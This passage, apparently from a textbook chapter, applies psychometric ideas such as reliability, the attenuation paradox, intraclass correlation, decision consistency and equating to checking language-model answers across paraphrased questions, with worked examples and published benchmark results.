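In the peer ratings, courtesy correlated 0.74 with honesty and 0.76 with school drive. Correcting the first correlation for attenuation gives 0.91, so the ratings of courtesy and honesty had nearly the same true scores. The ratings may have been reliable because students were judging whether they liked a classmate, or whether the classmate had a good reputation, and putting much the same judgment under each heading. Psychologists call this a halo effect. Campbell and Fiske mention an early case in which ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated 0.63 with ratings of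 their voices.

Courteous children may also really be honest and hard-working, but if both methods had measured such a general virtue, their scores should have agreed much better than they did. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the data showed strong effects of the methods and "almost total invalidity". We cannot tell from the figures which method was worse. The peer ratings could have been fairly accurate and the association test worthless, but nobody could have known this from the reliability of the ratings. Campbell and Fiske therefore describe reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones.

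The correction for attenuation removes only the effect of random error. It would raise the correlation between the word-problem test and mathematical skill only from 0.55 to 0.61, because reading still contributes to the true score. People who treat a corrected correlation as the correlation between the traits themselves assume that true scores measure those traits accurately. Borsboom attributes this assumption to several well-known authors and says it keeps returning despite repeated efforts to correct it.

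### When higher reliability lowers validity

Under some conditions, raising reliability makes a test less valid. The psychologist Jane Loevinger named this the attenuation paradox in 1954. Harold Gulliksen had recognized it in 1945, and Ledyard Tucker analysed it in 1946, according to Engelhard's *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (1993).

Tucker considered a test whose items are all equally difficult. If the items are perfectly reliable, they correlate perfectly with one another, so anyone who passes one item passes them all. Every student scores either zero or full marks. The test separates students above a certain level of ability from those below it but does not measure differences within either group.

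Suppose ability is normally distributed and a test has 30 items, each of which half the students pass. If the underlying tendency to pass an item is also normally distributed and correlates 0.6 with ability, the test's reliability is about 0.90 and its scores correlate about 0.94 with ability. If every item depends perfectly on ability, the reliability rises to 1.00 but the correlation with ability drops to 0.80. Both correlations are below their ceiling, the square root of the reliability, but the more reliable test's correlation is much further below it.

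Psychometricians disagreed about how much this matters in practice. In *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, Lord (1954) objected that an ordinary correlation is the wrong measure because the relation between scores and ability is curved. With a more suitable coefficient, the paradox shrank but did not disappear. Lord also thought that people greatly exaggerated how often it occurs in real achievement and aptitude tests. In *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, Engelhard quotes Tucker's advice that it is "safer for the reliabilities to be too high". That seems reasonable for ordinary tests, whose items are far from perfectly reliable, but five paraphrases of one question are closer to Tucker's extreme case. If a model always answers all five correctly or all five incorrectly, its score can only be five or zero, and the last four wordings give no information beyond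 the first.

Test writers can also lower validity when they raise reliability by choosing similar items. Suppose a test has five items with equal variances, and each correlates 0.30 with a criterion. The total score's correlation with the criterion then falls as the items correlate more strongly with one another.

| Correlation between items | Coefficient alpha | Validity of the total score |
|---|---|---|
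| 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Items that have little in common each contribute something new about the criterion. If five items correlate perfectly, their total is only as valid as a single item.

Smits and colleagues found this trade-off in data from 242 patients who had filled in a depression questionnaire and received a clinical diagnosis, which served as the criterion. From ten of the questions, the researchers chose the five that gave the highest alpha and, separately, the five that best predicted the diagnosis. The set chosen for reliability had an alpha of 0.80 and a validity of 0.33, while the set chosen for prediction had an alpha of 0.63 and a validity of 0.40. Only one question was in both sets. The full questionnaire of twenty questions also had a validity of 0.40.

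With 242 patients, the difference between 0.33 and 0.40 could be partly due to chance. The lower alpha also does not prove that the predictive set was less reliable, since Smits and colleagues show that alpha can be as low as zero for a test with a reliability of 0.8. The result is therefore better evidence against choosing items by alpha than against reliability itself.

In *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions*, Steger, Jankowsky and colleagues (2022) worked with a pool of 241 questions on health, on topics from the structure of the body to the treatment of illness. They argue that picking the questions that correlate most strongly with one another tends to narrow a test to one part of its subject, and in extreme cases leaves other parts out entirely. The scores become more consistent, but they no longer support the interpretation that a high scorer knows a lot about health.

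Paraphrases are even narrower, because they are all about one fact. Five matching answers about Rosalía's EP are poor evidence that a model can correctly answer other questions about Spanish pop music, though this doesn't matter if the user only wants that one fact.

### Two accounts of validity

Correlation with a criterion is one measure of validity, but psychometricians disagree about what validity is. On the most widely accepted account, it depends on the evidence for an interpretation of the scores. On a rival account, it depends on whether the thing being measured causes the scores.

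Lin traces the evidence-based account, on which validity is a matter of degree, from a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, through Samuel Messick's work in 1989, to the 2014 *Standards*. Cronbach and Meehl were concerned with attributes, such as anxiety, that have no single criterion. They proposed placing the attribute in a theory that predicts how it relates to other things, then checking whether the test scores show those relations. Messick treated validity as a single argument for an interpretation that draws on many kinds of evidence. The *Standards* list five kinds: test content, the processes that produce responses, relations among items, relations between scores and other variables, and the consequences of testing.

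Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose a simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. A mercury thermometer measures temperature because heat makes mercury expand, and this was true before anyone had collected evidence for it. On the evidence-based account, an instrument could become more valid because someone published a study, even though the instrument itself had not changed. Borsboom and colleagues avoid this by separating whether a test is valid from how anyone finds out.

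One of Borsboom's thought experiments, originally about parallel tests, helps show the difference. Suppose height and weight happen to correlate perfectly in some collection of objects. A tape measure would then predict the weight of every object, and its validity coefficient for weight would be close to 1. But adding weight to an object without changing its height would not change the tape's reading, so on the causal account the tape does not measure weight at all. Supporters of the evidence-based account could reach the same conclusion by looking at how the tape produces its readings, so the two accounts will often agree in practice.

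On the evidence-based account, five matching answers are one piece of evidence that the title is correct. The strength of this evidence depends on how often stable answers of this kind are right. The user can add other evidence, such as the model's record on similar questions with known answers. An interpretation can be well supported and still be false, so the title could be wrong even when the evidence is strong.

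The causal account concerns how the answer came about. The EP has a title, so the attribute exists, whereas researchers who give a language model an anxiety questionnaire can't assume that the model has anxiety to measure. Reviews and track listings repeat the title, some of them enter the training data, and training makes the model likely to produce it. If the answer arose this way, a different title would have led to a different answer. If the model instead generates a typical Spanish title, or repeats a mistake from one web page, it might have given the same answer whatever the EP was called. Similarly, in Lin's example, a clinical thermometer in boiling water stays at its maximum reading, which is perfectly stable but hardly depends on how hot the water is.

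The causal definition is too weak to guarantee a correct answer. The thermometer with the two-degree offset satisfies it, since hotter baths produce higher readings. So does the test of word problems, if we read the definition literally, because mathematical skill causes some of the variation in scores. Conversely, a lucky guess can be correct without any causal link to the fact. A user who cares only about the EP may accept a lucky guess, but has no reason to expect another on the next question.

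Still, the causal account explains why a paraphrase check gives so little direct evidence of correctness. To find out whether a thermometer responds to temperature, we change the temperature and watch the reading. A paraphrase check rewords one question and keeps the fact the same, so it can test whether the answer depends on the wording but not whether it depends on the fact.

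## Computing reliability from one model's answers to paraphrased questions

Every reliability coefficient so far has compared the differences between objects, such as the eighth graders' mathematical skill, with the size of the errors. The user with five matching Rosalía answers has only one model and one question, and with a single object, the variance of the true scores is zero. The formula gives zero if the answers vary and zero divided by zero, which is undefined, if they all match.

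The user can compute a reliability coefficient by adding either models or questions, and this choice determines what the coefficient means. A user who wants to keep only one question needs a different statistic.

### Models or questions as the objects of measurement

Stanford AIMS Lab treats models as the test takers, so a high coefficient means that other questions and prompts would rank the models in much the same order. In one of the chapter's simulations, a single graded answer has a reliability of about 0.09, because whether a model gets one question right depends mostly on the question and on chance. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a test of 100 such questions would have a reliability of about 0.91, so a benchmark can rank models well even though each answer is weak evidence of which model is better.

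The coefficient can also be very low. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines a number read from models' internal activations, using 36 prompt wrappers around the test items. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in that number. With one wrapper and one sample of items, the reliability was 0.018, so another wrapper could easily have produced a different ranking of the models.

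Neither result helps someone who wants to know about one model's answers, for which the objects of measurement should be questions. The model answers many questions, each asked in several wordings. A high coefficient means that it gets the same questions right and the same ones wrong when the wording changes. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) also uses questions as the objects, but with repeated runs instead of different wordings.

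Other studies use the language model as the measuring instrument. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) treats patients as the objects of measurement and the choice of model, prompt template and format as sources of error. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), the object of measurement is each model's profile of preferences across a set of outcomes. If the profile changes completely with the instrument, the measurement describes a pairing of model and instrument instead of the model. For factual questions, the corresponding profile would be which facts each model knows.

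| Object of measurement | Sources of error | What a high coefficient means |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Questions, wordings, runs | Other questions and wordings would rank the models similarly |
| Questions put to one model | Wordings, runs | Other wordings would leave the same questions right and the same ones wrong |
| Patients whom a model rates | Models, prompts, formats | Other models and prompts would rank the patients similarly |

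The second row is the closest to a paraphrase check, but even its coefficient describes a set of questions, so it can't be used as the reliability of the single answer about Rosalía.

### Agreement on a single question

For a single question, the user can ask how likely two wordings, drawn at random from all acceptable rewordings, are to get the same answer. Suppose the model gives one answer with probability p₁, another with probability p₂, and so on. Both draws produce the first answer with probability p₁², both produce the second with probability p₂², and therefore

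Agreement = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

This is one minus the chance of a mismatch, which was among the measures of agreement for the five Rosalía prompts.

A model that gives the right title under 90% of wordings and one particular wrong title under the other 10% has an agreement of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. So does a model that gives the wrong title under 90% and the right one under 10%. The formula doesn't account for which answer is correct, so testing more wordings would estimate agreement more precisely but wouldn't distinguish the two models.

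This symmetry holds only if the wrong answers are the same. A model that gives the right title for 10% of wordings and splits the rest evenly among nine wrong titles has an agreement of 0.10. Low agreement can therefore reveal that a model is guessing.

Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, use a simpler measure. They put each fact to a model in five sentence templates and record the share of templates that yield the model's chosen answer. If the most common answer has a share of s, the agreement lies between s² and s, so the two measures are close when s is near 1. Like the agreement, the share doesn't measure whether the answer is correct.

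Both measures are imprecise with only five wordings. If four of the five answers are Rosalía, drawing with replacement gives an agreement of 0.68, but some of those draws pair a wording with itself and so always match. Six of the ten pairs of different wordings match, and 0.60 is a better estimate for the wider pool of rewordings. When all five answers match, both calculations give 1, although the true figure may be lower. Five matching answers are fairly weak evidence even of stability, because a model that gives the same title under 90% of all acceptable rewordings will pass a check with five random ones 59% of the time, and a model that does so under 80% will pass about a third of the time.

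For numerical answers, reliability can be measured by the spread of the answers instead of their agreement. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) computes two standard deviations for each model and question, one over 10 random seeds with the wording fixed and one over 30 wordings with random sampling switched off. If a model gives fewer than two valid responses across the seeds, for example because it refuses to answer, the study marks the standard deviation over seeds as undefined. Recording zero would have made refusal look like perfect stability. A paraphrase check makes the same error if it counts five refusals as five matching answers.

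### The intraclass correlation across many questions

With an answer key and a set of questions, a tester can grade every answer as 1 or 0. Let p be a question's chance of getting a right answer under a randomly drawn wording, and let m be the average of p over the questions, which is the model's accuracy. The variance of the grades is m(1 − m), and it has two parts:

m(1 − m) = Var(p) + average of p(1 − p)

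The first part comes from differences between questions. The second comes from grades that change within a question as the wording changes. The first part's share of the total is the intraclass correlation:

Intraclass correlation = Var(p) / (m(1 − m))

This is the reliability formula from classical test theory, with questions in place of people and p in place of the true score. It equals the correlation between the two columns of grades that a tester would get by drawing two wordings of every question, so it is the direct counterpart of a parallel-forms coefficient.

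Suppose a model has p = 0.9 on half the questions and p = 0.1 on the other half. The mean is 0.5 and every p lies 0.4 from it, so Var(p) is 0.16 and the intraclass correlation is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. A second model has p = 0.95 on every question. Its p doesn't vary, so Var(p) and the intraclass correlation are both zero. Yet two wordings of a question get the same grade with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, compared with 0.82 for the first model.

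| The model's chance of a right answer | Accuracy | Agreement between grades | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on half the questions, 0.1 on the rest | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 on every question | 0.95 | 0.905 | 0 |
| 0.05 on every question | 0.05 | 0.905 | 0 |
| 1 on a tenth of the questions, 0 on the rest | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |

The questions in the middle two rows differ too little from one another, a problem psychometricians call restriction of range. The students in Traub and Rowley's example of the improving instructor also differed too little.

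Another limitation is that the coefficient measures consistency, not correctness. The model in the last row is wrong on nine questions out of ten but has a perfect coefficient, because it is always wrong on the same nine. Swapping right and wrong answers throughout a dataset leaves the intraclass correlation unchanged. Computing it requires an answer key, which computing agreement does not, and a tester who has the key can learn more about correctness from the model's accuracy.

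Restriction of range also affects published results. Mustahsan and colleagues ran two models 64 times on each of the 26 hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants with tools. GPT-4o with web search had an accuracy of 6.6% and an intraclass correlation of 0.304, and GPT-5 with web search had 44.2% and 0.629. Mustahsan and colleagues take the higher coefficient as a sign that GPT-5 was more consistent. Rearranging the formulas above gives

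Average agreement between grades = 1 − 2m(1 − m)(1 − intraclass correlation)

By this calculation, two runs of the same question got the same grade about 91% of the time for GPT-4o and 82% for GPT-5. GPT-4o's grades matched more often because it nearly always failed.

Mustahsan and colleagues warn that a low coefficient can reflect too little variation in difficulty. But they also advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation rises with it, which seems wrong as a general rule. Following that advice would mean rejecting an upgrade from the model in the first row of the table to the one in the second. The coefficient is more useful for comparing models of equal accuracy. In their example, two agents both score 73%, and their coefficients of 0.66 and 0.30 imply agreement of 87% and 72%.

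*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) splits the variance in the same way, but uses altered prompts instead of repeated runs. Differences between versions of the same question accounted for roughly half the variance for most of the open-weight models tested, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The alterations included typos and stray characters as well as paraphrases, so these shares are not estimates for paraphrasing alone. On two of the benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA, the within-question share exceeded half, which Romanou and colleagues attribute to saturation. Many models now do well on most of the questions, so scores differ less from one question to another.

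### Decision consistency and decision accuracy

Pass-fail testing is a closer match for a model's discrete answers. An examiner who only decides whether candidates pass can tolerate a score that moves from 15 to 17 if the decision stays the same. The relevant statistic is decision consistency, the proportion of test takers who would get the same decision on two forms.

Brennan and Lee (2006), in *Correcting for Bias in Single-Administration Decision Consistency Indexes*, describe a method that Subkoviak published in 1976. It starts with one test taker at a time:

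Consistency = (chance of passing)² + (chance of failing)²

The examiner then averages the result over the group. For example, suppose a student who would answer 70% of all such items correctly takes a 20-item test with a pass mark of 12. If the items are a random sample, the student passes with probability 0.89 and fails with probability 0.11, which gives a consistency of 0.80. Subkoviak needed only one form because the student's score on it gives an estimate of the 70%.

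*Classification Consistency and Accuracy Under the Compound Multinomial Model* (Lee, 2005) extends the calculation to more than two categories by summing the squared probabilities of all the categories. If the categories are possible titles for Rosalía's EP, this sum is exactly the agreement formula for a single question. Psychometric consistency can therefore be defined for one test taker, without any variance across a group.

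Many tests produce scores that are not simple counts of right answers. For these tests, Livingston and Lewis (1993), in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores*, first use the score's reliability to calculate an effective test length, the number of separate right-or-wrong items the test is equivalent to. They then estimate how true scores are distributed and how the observed scores of someone with a given true score would vary on another form. In most cases, their estimates of consistency were within one percentage point of the actual value. The method assumes that a test taker's results on the two forms are independent given the true score, which may not hold for a model's answers to two paraphrases.

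Decision accuracy is the chance that the decision matches the test taker's true classification, which is the one their true score would produce. "True classification" can be misunderstood in the same way as "true score". The student in the example has a true score of 14 out of 20, which is above the pass mark, so the decision is accurate whenever the student passes, which has a probability of 0.89. Lee and Harris consider decision accuracy closer to validity than consistency is. But a student who passes a mathematics test mainly through reading skill has a passing true score, so another pass would still count as accurate.

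For a model, the equivalent of the true classification is the answer it gives most often across all acceptable wordings. A model that gives the same wrong title under 90% of wordings therefore has a decision accuracy of 0.90 on that question, because each repetition of its usual mistake counts as accurate.

In practice nobody knows the true score. Lee notes that a common estimate uses the observed score instead and treats the decision the test produced as the true one. A user who takes the majority answer from five paraphrases as the standard does something similar. The result estimates how well a single wording reproduces the majority answer, which can be useful if the user plans to ask later questions only once.

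A decision can also be consistent simply because nearly everyone passes. To allow for this, psychometricians often report kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

Kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here chance agreement is the squared proportion who pass plus the squared proportion who fail. In one of Brennan and Lee's simulations of a 20-item test, a pass mark of 3 gave a consistency of 0.966. Chance alone would have given 0.953, so kappa was only 0.28. Moving the pass mark to 9 lowered the consistency to 0.775 but raised kappa to 0.51.

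For answers graded right or wrong, kappa equals the intraclass correlation, so it is zero for the model with p = 0.95 on every question. Agreement shows how often another wording would have changed the grade. Kappa and the intraclass correlation show whether the model tends to get the same questions right and wrong under each wording. Reporting agreement together with accuracy avoids most of the confusion.

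### Questions, wordings and runs

If random sampling is on, an answer can change because the wording changed or because the model happened to sample something else. Generalizability theory separates such sources by giving each its own variance. For one model, the grade on a particular run is

Grade = average + question effect + wording effect + run effect

In a paraphrase check, each wording usually belongs to only one question. For example, "Name the EP that Rosalía released in 2019" can't be used to ask about anything else. The effect of a wording is therefore specific to its question.

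Suppose a model has an accuracy of 70%, so its grades have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and that 0.12 of this variance comes from questions, 0.06 from wordings and 0.03 from runs. The probability that two grades differ is twice the variance from sources they don't share. Two runs of the same wording therefore disagree 6% of the time, and two wordings of the same question disagree 18% of the time, for an agreement rate of 0.82.

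A user without an answer key can make a similar comparison by checking how often the answers match. If answers match 94% of the time between two runs of the same wording and 82% of the time between two different wordings, the change in wording accounts for the 12-point difference.

Repeating one prompt can't reveal this difference. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that resampling a fixed prompt measures only the noise of the sampler. In one of its simulated scenarios, a judge model's scores depend on how its instructions are phrased but never vary once the phrasing is fixed, so repeated runs would make the judge look perfectly reliable. The same limit applies to *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024), which estimates reliability from repeated judgments by one model.

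Some studies apply the same prompt templates to every question, for example a formal and a casual version. A formal tone might lower accuracy by five points on every question, or it might hurt only some of them. A uniform drop keeps the questions in the same order of difficulty, so it matters only when measuring the level of accuracy. Generalizability theory therefore has a coefficient for relative comparisons that ignores shifts common to all the objects measured, which here are the questions. Its coefficient for absolute levels counts those shifts as error, so it is never higher than the relative one.

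### Using a pilot study to choose the design

Before a large study, testers can run a small one to estimate the variances. Suppose a pilot has 40 questions with five wordings each and two runs of each wording, or 400 answers. The calculation starts with the smallest source:

1. The variance between two runs of the same wording estimates the run variance, here 0.03.
2. The tester averages the two runs of each wording. The variance of these averages within a question should be the wording variance plus half the run variance, or 0.075. Subtracting 0.015 leaves 0.06 for wordings.
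3. The tester averages all ten grades for each question. The variance between questions should be the question variance plus a fifth of the wording variance and a tenth of the run variance, or 0.135. Subtracting 0.015 leaves 0.12 for questions.

Real pilot studies give only rough estimates, and the subtraction can produce a negative variance estimate. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* keeps negative estimates while solving for the other components but reports them as zero.

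Each wording needs a second run because, as Stanford AIMS Lab explains, a real interaction between question and wording looks the same as a lucky guess when there is only one answer per combination. Romanou and colleagues ran each altered prompt only once, so they interpret their estimate as an upper limit on the effect of the alterations.

With the three variances, the tester can predict the coefficient for any number of wordings (W) and runs of each wording (R):

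Coefficient = question variance / (question variance + wording variance/W + run variance/(W × R))

| Wordings per question | Runs per wording | Answers per question | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 1 | 25 | 0.97 |

Even unlimited runs of one wording would give a reliability of only 0.67, while seven wordings with one run each give 0.90. Each new wording comes with a new run, so adding wordings averages out variation between wordings and between runs. Once the pilot has separated the two, more runs of the same wording are rarely a good use of the budget.

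The best balance between questions and wordings depends on what the tester wants to measure. To estimate the model's overall accuracy, the tester should use more questions, because the choice of questions also adds error. With the same variances, 100 questions in five wordings each give a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, whereas 500 questions in one wording each give 2.0 points for the same number of answers. Measuring how stable the answer to a given question is requires more wordings of that question.

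Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested this kind of planning on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, with overall accuracy as the target. A 30-question pilot indicated that the budget should go first to more questions and then, once all the questions were used, to more prompt variants. Asking each question three times in one wording produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the planned design. Asking each question once in one wording worked well until all the questions were used. Its error then stopped falling, and at larger budgets the planned design had about half as much error.

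In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, by contrast, adding prompt wrappers would have improved reliability much more than adding items. An unlimited number of items would have raised the reliability from 0.018 to only 0.021, but an unlimited number of wrappers would have raised it to 0.541. The study also shows how easily testers can overstate the benefit of using many wordings. Its 36 wrappers combined six versions of one element with six of another, so they were less varied than 36 independent wrappers. An analysis that ignored this gave the full design a coefficient of 0.629, while the correct analysis gave 0.257. A tester who generates 30 paraphrases by combining six tones with five sentence structures could make the same mistake.

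Messing found that prompt wording contributed only 2.7% of the variance on MMLU, which seems to conflict with the large shares in *Brittlebench*. Most of the difference probably arises because the percentages describe different kinds of variance. Messing's figure is for the variance of an average over 200 questions, where changes that affect one question at a time largely cancel out. The *Brittlebench* figures are for single graded answers, where such changes count in full, and they also include the effects of typos and random variation between runs. A small wording effect on a benchmark average is therefore little reassurance to a user with one question, who is affected by variation in single answers.

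The 2.7% also depends on which prompts count as versions of the same question. Messing excluded a fifth variant, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, because it changed the answer format. The models' responses to it were often cut off. Including the variant and marking those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share to 70%.

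## Whether paraphrases are equivalent forms

Test publishers also need different versions of a test to be equivalent, and they have standard procedures for this. They write different items for each form to the same specification, try them out on test takers, and adjust the scores for any remaining difference in difficulty. Someone who builds a paraphrase check starts from a single item and rewords it, usually with a language model. The rewordings vary less than alternate forms do, but they may still differ in difficulty.

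### How publishers build and equate forms

The Army Alpha, an intelligence test for military recruits in the First World War, had several forms to prevent cheating. According to Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, the test's developers assigned items to forms at random to make the forms about equally difficult. They then checked this on real data, kept only the forms that passed, and treated scores on those forms as interchangeable.

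Later publishers adjusted the scores as well, a step known as equating. Levine (1955), in *Equating the Score Scales of Alternate Forms*, counts two forms as equated when a single group of test takers has the same mean and standard deviation on both. Levine thought test construction was too imprecise to achieve this by itself, so publishers had to run an experiment and adjust the scores. In the simplest design, everyone takes both forms, and half take form 1 first while the other half take form 2 first, so that the effects of practice and fatigue cancel out. Kolen (1988), in *Traditional Equating Methodology*, gives the example of a 100-item test on which a group averages 72 on form 1 and 77 on form 2, which makes form 2 five points easier on average.

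To match the standard deviations too, the publisher converts a score x on form 2 to the scale of form 1:

Equated score = mean₁ + (SD₁/SD₂) × (x − mean₂)

If the standard deviations are 10 on form 1 and 8 on form 2, a score of 85 on form 2 becomes 72 + (10/8) × 8 = 82.

Equating corrects for differences in difficulty but, as Kolen stresses, not for differences in content. It also doesn't correct for differences that affect only some test takers. If form 2 covers a topic that only one of two students has studied, equating still applies the same score conversion to both.

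A paraphrase check can't use this repair because a tester can't adjust text, such as the title of an EP, the way a publisher can subtract five points from a score. The tester therefore has to find and remove unequal wordings before running the check.

### New questions and new wordings

Researchers who test language models often call rewordings "alternate forms". *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) evaluates tests of sexism, racism and morality that psychologists designed for people. Its alternate forms contain the same items, which GPT-5 rephrased and two researchers then adjusted by hand. Traub and Rowley describe alternate forms that contain different items, written in pairs that test the same skill and are equally difficult. A matching item for the Rosalía question might ask which EP another Spanish singer released in another year.

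A model may give one of these titles correctly but not the other, so its score on a short test depends partly on the choice of singers. New items reveal this error, but paraphrases reveal only error from the choice of wording.

In the pilot study from the previous section, the variances were 0.12 for questions, 0.06 for wordings and 0.03 for runs. Suppose a tester gives the model 50 questions, then gives it the same 50 in new wordings. The difference between the two accuracies has a variance of 2 × (0.06 + 0.03)/50, so its standard deviation is 6.0 percentage points. If the second form has 50 new questions instead, the question variance also counts, which raises the standard deviation to 9.2 points. A tester who used only paraphrases would underestimate how much the model's score depends on the particular test.

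### Generating and screening the rewordings

Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write each rewording on a single line. They screened the rewordings in four ways, each of which catches some faults and misses others: a limit on shared words, a judge model, a test of whether the original and the rewording implied each other, and a human review.

Overlap, the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the shorter text, had to be below 0.8. "What EP did Rosalía release in 2019?" has seven words and shares four with "Name the EP that Rosalía released in 2019", an overlap of 0.57. Changing only "What" to "Which" gives 0.86, which is too high. But the filter ignores sentence structure, so "What EP did Rosalía put out during 2019?" passes with 0.71.

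The judge was also GPT-4.1-mini, so a misreading that spoiled a paraphrase could also lead the judge to approve it.

The implication test used a different model and required a score of at least 0.75 in both directions. Checking both directions matters because a rewording can add a detail. A request for an EP from the autumn of 2019 implies a request for one from 2019, but not the reverse. Implication is strictly a relation between statements, so applying it to questions is an approximation.

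The five human reviewers agreed with the automatic filters on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and 96.9% of those from SimpleQA. Agreement was lower for mathematics, at 94.6% for MATH-500 and 92.4% for GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems. A word problem usually has several sentences and numbers, so a paraphraser can lose or distort more details.

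An error rate of 7.6% per pair becomes more serious in a set of paraphrases. The GSM8K questions had 8.44 rewordings each on average. If 7.6% of rewordings are flawed and flaws fall at random, 47% of sets with eight rewordings contain at least one flawed rewording. The real share is probably lower, since flaws are likely to cluster in problems that are hard to reword, and some flaws don't affect the answer. Still, a check that fails a model for one conflicting answer needs paraphrases with far fewer flaws than a check based on the majority answer.

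Faghih and colleagues also tried requiring a second judge model to approve each GSM8K pair, which raised agreement with the human reviewers to about 97.7%. An average of 7.30 rewordings per question survived when the second judge was GPT-5, but only 4.37 when it was GPT-5.4-mini. Judge models evidently differ a lot in how strictly they interpret "the same meaning".

### Average accuracy and individual answers

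The experiment covered 13 models, from the very small Qwen3 0.6B to GPT-4.1, on the four benchmarks. With random sampling off, average accuracy across wordings was usually within five percentage points of accuracy on the original wording, and the largest gap was 7.3 points.

Grades on individual questions changed much more. The highest rates came from small Qwen models, where the most common grade across the paraphrases differed from the grade on the original wording for up to 23% of questions, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained at least two different grades. For GPT-4.1, the first rate ranged from 3% to 14% across the benchmarks and the second from 8% to 30%. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models and those that reasoned at length before answering were more stable. All 13 models are older, so current ones may well change their answers less often.

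Parallel forms should have equal average scores, apart from random error, but equal averages are not enough to show that forms are parallel. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3 1.7B was 16.9% accurate both on the original wordings and by majority vote across the paraphrases. However, the grade changed on 23% of the questions, and the gains and losses happened to cancel.

On GSM8K, even the average scores were unequal. All 13 models averaged 3.3 to 6.4 points lower on the paraphrases than on the original wording. The table shows five of these models, including those with the smallest and largest drops.

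| Model | Original wording | Average across wordings | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80.6% | 77.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 89.7% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.8% | 71.4% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 62.7% | 58.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94.2% | 88.9% | 92.4% |

All the models answered paraphrases from the same process, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because one batch of bad rewordings would lower every score. Chance in the selection of problems can't easily explain the falls. GPT-4.1's score fell by 4.3 points on 970 problems, with a standard error of at most about 1.3 points. The original GSM8K wordings and their paraphrases fail the equal-means test for parallel forms.

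Unequal averages do less harm when the purpose is to rank models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used five paraphrases of each of 53,966 questions. The models' scores dropped significantly, but their ranking stayed largely the same, as one would expect if the paraphrases were harder for all models to a similar degree.

Sometimes the shift differs between models. The TruthfulQA paraphrases raised the average accuracy of Qwen3 4B by 2.9 points and lowered that of Qwen3 32B by 3.9. According to Moses, one requirement for equating is that the conversion should be the same for every group of test takers, but no single correction for difficulty would suit both of these models.

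### Why the reworded problems had lower scores

One possible explanation is that models remember the original wording. GSM8K has been public since 2021, and copies of its problems may be in the training data. If a model relies on familiar phrasing, its accuracy should fall when the wording changes but the required knowledge does not. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) uses this reasoning to look for memorization in 100 MMLU questions. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, similarly interprets a fall in accuracy on reworded school science questions as a sign of memorization or brittleness.

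This inference works only if the new wording is as easy and as sound as the old one. In the MMLU study, one set of variants replaced names with descriptions, such as an event associated with the person. A model has to work out who is meant before it can answer, so accuracy could fall without any memorization. Navarro Carranza used two models with about seven billion parameters to write the paraphrases and to answer them, and models of that size are likely to introduce some errors when they paraphrase.

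Faghih and colleagues doubt that memorization can be the whole explanation, because models also succeeded on paraphrases after failing on the original. Their percentages imply that, by majority vote, GPT-4.1 lost about 17 GSM8K problems that it had solved in the original wording and gained about 13 that it had missed. These gains are evidence against a pure memorization account, but memorization could still have contributed, because ordinary sensitivity to wording would produce some changes in both directions even if the original had an advantage. The TruthfulQA results are slightly better evidence. That benchmark became public at about the same time as GSM8K, but five of the 13 models were more accurate, on average, on its paraphrases than on the original questions.

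Flawed paraphrases explain the GSM8K pattern better, at least for the strongest models. Rewordings are graded against the original problem's answer, which will usually be wrong if the rewording drops a number or changes a condition. If 7.6% of rewordings were flawed, a model with 94% accuracy could lose up to 7.1 points, and GPT-4.1 lost 4.3. A few bad rewordings per set would also lower the average much more than the majority vote. Across the 13 models, the average fell by 5.2 points and the majority vote by 1.3.

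The stricter screening supports this account. With GPT-5 as a second judge, the share of GSM8K problems on which the majority grade differed from the original grade fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. Each drop is only ten or so problems, and stricter screening may also tend to keep rewordings that are closer to the original. But closer rewordings should have helped the weaker models too, and the rate hardly moved for GPT-3.5 (12.7% to 12.8%) and rose for Qwen3 0.6B (17.7% to 18.8%). Much of the weaker models' instability therefore seems to be real.

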